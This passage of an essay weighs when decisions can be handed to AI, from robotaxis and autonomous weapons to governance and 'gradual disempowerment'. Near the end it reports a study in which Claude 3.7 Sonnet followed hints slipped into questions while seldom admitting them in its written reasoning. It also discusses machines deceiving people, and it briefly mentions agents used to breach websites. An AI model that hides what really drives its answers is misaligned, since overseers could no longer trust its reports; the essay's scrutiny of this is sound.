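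Agents that users can assign to any task lack most of driving's other advantages. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) mentions a hacker who used AI agents to breach more than a hundred company websites. Such different uses have no common unit, like miles driven, for measuring error rates, and no typical human to compare with. A company can create these advantages by narrowing the agent's job. If an agent may only decide on refunds of up to $50, the company can count wrong refunds, compare them with its staff's, reverse most of them and cap the loss. The case for driverless cars extends fairly well to an agent like that, but hardly at all to one with a credit card and open-ended instructions.

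### Decisions that people should perhaps never cede

The argument so far assumes that a machine with good enough results may act alone. Some philosophers deny this for certain decisions, especially the decision to kill. One objection to autonomous weapons that Wheeler lists is that a machine can't respect the value of a human life or understand its loss, so letting it kill someone is an affront to the victim's dignity.

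Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, bases this objection on a theory of responsibility. If you wrong someone, they can demand your reasons, and you can justify yourself, admit fault or show remorse. On this view, moral life consists of such demands between people who recognise one another's right to make them. A machine may produce correct outputs, but it doesn't recognise anyone's right to an answer. Battaglia concludes that giving machines authority over life and death is wrong however advanced they become.

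The roboticist Ronald Arkin takes the opposite side. According to Battaglia, Arkin argues that autonomous weapons could keep soldiers out of danger, aim more precisely, and follow the laws of war without fatigue or fear. He concludes that refusing to use them would be unethical if they saved lives.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) offer two further arguments in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. The first is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules, and that it requires capacities a robot can't have, such as moral imagination or the ability to perceive a fact as morally important. This argument is somewhat dated, since today's systems learn from examples rather than follow a programmer's list, but whether they perceive anything as morally important remains open.

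Purves and colleagues' other argument would hold even if a machine always chose correctly. A soldier might enlist because he hates the enemy's race, but kill only legitimate targets. His conduct would look faultless, but something would still be wrong with it because he wouldn't be acting for the right reasons. They think a machine can't act for the right reasons either, because it lacks the beliefs, desires or moral perception that acting for a reason involves.

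The comparison between an autonomous weapon and a hateful soldier may not work. The soldier disturbs us because of his hatred, which a machine doesn't have. If acting without reasons is only one defect to weigh against other considerations, saving enough lives could outweigh it. The argument therefore gives us a reason against using such weapons, but doesn't show that we should never use them.

### Choosing between victims on the road

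Driverless cars seem to face the same objection in the *trolley problem*, a thought experiment in which someone must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Wheeler describes how researchers adapted it into a huge online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare. People almost everywhere preferred to save humans over animals, but many other preferences varied between cultures. Wheeler doubts that cars could act on such preferences when they struggle to classify a woman with a bicycle.

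Driverless cars would seldom have the chance to choose between victims. The car would have to be unable to stop for either, have the room and grip to steer, and detect whom each path would hit. A car that detects all this in time to choose has usually had time to brake. Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian in 271.3 million miles. Even if all seven had involved such a choice, which nothing suggests, that would be one every 39 million miles.

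A milder version of the choice comes up all the time. When a car passes a cyclist, every extra inch of room it gives her may bring it closer to oncoming traffic. Over millions of miles, these margins affect who gets hurt. But engineers choose them in advance, regulators can inspect them, and people can argue about whether cyclists should get more room. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving also addressed the dramatic cases in advance when it ruled out choosing victims by age, sex or other personal features.

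The demand that a system act for the right reasons has little force for driverless cars. A car doesn't brake for a child out of concern for her, and an airbag doesn't inflate out of concern either, but her parents want both to work. A robotaxi's mistakes can kill, but it does not exercise authority over life and death in Battaglia's sense, because its purpose is to avoid hitting anyone.

### Weapons that select people

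An autonomous weapon may have to decide whether to take a life routinely, as Wheeler notes, and not just in a rare emergency. It also lacks most of the features that help in driving. Armies can limit where they release it, as Wood recommends, and it can hold fire much as a car can stop, which is safe for the people it might shoot but not always for the soldiers it protects. But the enemy adapts, so a good record in one battle may not carry over to the next. After an attack there may be nobody left to establish who was a civilian, and the side that fired has a motive not to investigate. Arkin's claim that machines would kill fewer innocent people may be true, but nobody has anything like Waymo's data to support it.

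If an autonomous weapon were shown to kill fewer civilians, the dignity objection, that a machine can't value the life it takes, would require an army to use a method that killed more of them. That would be hard to justify to the victims' families. Supporters of the objection would also have to explain why older weapons are acceptable, since a shell can't value a life either, and the gunner who fires it at a map reference may never see whom it kills. Their best reply is that the gunner has at least decided that someone there may be killed, and can answer for that decision. The objection is therefore weak against an anti-missile system and much stronger against a weapon that sorts the people in a street into fighters and bystanders. The lack of evidence that this second kind of weapon would kill fewer civilians is another reason to refuse it.

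Wheeler suspects that the public may not really have the power to stop its military from ceding control to autonomous systems. The Dispatches essay *AI and Its Discontents* recounts that in February 2026 the Trump administration banned Anthropic from government contracts after the company would not let the government use its product for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control.

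### Rule by algorithm

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher argues that public decisions are legitimate only if the people subject to them can take part in them and understand them. Officials increasingly rely on software that allows the public to do neither. The better the software's results, the stronger the pressure to use it. Danaher compares this with rule by experts, who may know more than the rest of us about what should be done without having any right to command us. He doubts that resisting such systems, or adapting to them, for instance by having people review the software, would fully remove the threat to legitimacy.

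A driverless taxi obeys traffic laws that elected bodies made, so it doesn't threaten legitimacy in this way. Software that set speed limits or decided which neighbourhoods got buses would come closer to doing so. Government as a whole lacks the advantages that driving has. It has no limits outside which someone else can take over, and it can't safely stop when something goes wrong. The effects of a policy may take decades to appear. Most importantly, people disagree about what counts as a good result. Everyone wants fewer crashes, but some want lower taxes and others want better hospitals. Politics exists largely to settle such disagreements, and no one could show that a machine governed better without settling them first.

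Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose power without anyone deciding to give it up. As AI replaces people's labour and thinking across the economy, culture and the state, it can weaken people's means of controlling those systems, including voting and consumer choice. For example, a government that no longer needed its citizens to work, pay taxes or serve as officials might have less reason to listen to them. The concern is the combined effect of many decisions to replace people with AI, each of which could seem reasonable on its own.

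### The dispute of November 2026

Driverless cars became an example in a public argument about handing other decisions to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported on 25 November that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Supporters of this view argued that once statistics show that machines drive more safely, it is logical for people to drive much less or not at all, and that the same should hold for other decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for people to keep agency over the future.

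Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He had mixed views on letting AI complete tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, but thought more freedom for AI was "clearly desirable in many cases" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He accepted that society might need to slow some uses to protect jobs, and to limit how far AI builds its own successors without supervision.

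Critics of Anthropic's chief executive could cite his remarks from February, when he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. But he had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. The Straits Times notes in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) that his reply did not address the earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report. Castro (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the executives may differ less than they sound, and Altman had used the same phrase, "terrible idea", about a gradual handover.

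Amodei's distinction explains why the argument from driverless cars applies to fewer systems than its supporters want. Driverless cars are safer by a measure nearly everyone accepts, and no such measure exists for running a society. But many jobs fit both of his categories. Software that decides who gets unemployment benefit completes a task, but it also exercises the state's power over people who may go hungry. For such cases, it seems more useful to ask whether the people affected agree on what a good result would be, can challenge a decision, and can get rid of the system.

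Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for replacing people with machines. Legislators do vote on parts of it. Britain's Parliament passed an Act on automated vehicles, and Utah authorised its pilot. But no legislature has decided how many such jobs to hand over to machines in total, which is the decision that concerns Kulveit and colleagues.

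Others think the question is already settled. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with someone at a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to end up ruling humanity, though he didn't want it to. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, calls this the industry's "silent consensus". The Harvard Crimson reports that he thinks people in the industry share it because it feels inevitable to them, not because they think it is good, and that he urged his audience to reject it. The history of driverless cars gives some support to his view that people can reject it. California took Cruise's cars off the road after one serious crash, although the company and its investors had strong reasons to continue.

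### Machines that act on their own reasons

So far, it has been easier to justify leaving a machine unmonitored when it governs itself less. Wheeler, by contrast, speculates that a machine able to reflect on its actions and form its own life-plan might be safer. Hooker and Kim (2019) go further in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* and argue that a fully autonomous machine could not act unethically.

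They distinguish autonomy from independence. California's law, they point out, defines autonomous technology as able to drive without a person's active control or monitoring. For Hooker and Kim that is only independence, and it is dangerous by itself. An independent robot carer might cook its owner's cat for dinner. Their argument for the safety of real autonomy has four steps:

1. An action is autonomous only if the agent's own reasons can explain it.
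2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are simply conditions that reasons must meet to be coherent.
4. So no autonomous action is unethical.

The third step comes from Immanuel Kant. If a reason justifies my action, it must justify the same action for anyone in my position. Suppose I lie because it is convenient. If everyone did this, nobody would believe anyone and my lie would fail, so convenience cannot justify it. Hooker and Kim apply this test to a self-driving ambulance that uses its siren to save time on routine trips. If all ambulances did so, drivers would ignore sirens. A programmer could hide the problem by writing a separate rule for each route and hour, since no single rule would make drivers ignore sirens, but the test applies to the real reason behind all the rules.

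A second principle forbids interfering with other agents' plans. A robot may still pull you out of the way of a car you haven't noticed, because you planned to cross only if the road was clear. None of this requires feelings, so Hooker and Kim think a machine could in principle qualify, though they don't claim that anyone can build such a machine yet or that anyone should.

Much of the reassurance comes from how Hooker and Kim define autonomy. If a machine deceives us for its own convenience, they can reply that it wasn't truly autonomous, but it has still deceived us. The entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the Kantian tradition with Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Philosophers dispute the thesis, but a machine whose goal is to make paperclips seems to pass the first test,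 since its reason would not undermine itself if every machine acted on it. Only the rule against interfering with others would stop it, and only if it accepted that rule.

A machine's reasons are also hard to find out. Hooker and Kim themselves say that a neural network's output causes a robot's behaviour without being a reason for it, so the robot must also supply reasons that really explain what it does. Language models now write out their reasoning, but Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) found this an unreliable guide. When they slipped hints into questions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to follow a hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. A machine could therefore pass an ethical test on the reasons it gave while acting because of something else.

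Battaglia would reject the proposal because she doesn't think machines can take part in giving and asking for reasons. Even if Battaglia is wrong, people would need good grounds to trust machines that acted on their own judgements of right and wrong, since Hooker and Kim permit a robot to use force that prevents only unethical behaviour, such as grabbing a thief's arm. Wheeler acknowledges that some people doubt a machine could ever have the empathy his proposal requires.

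The software in the car that hit Elaine Herzberg in Tempe failed to predict where she was going, so a machine with perfect moral character could have hit her too. A robotaxi that detects people well, records why it braked and has no life plan to revise would be safer than a conscientious one that can't detect them in the dark.
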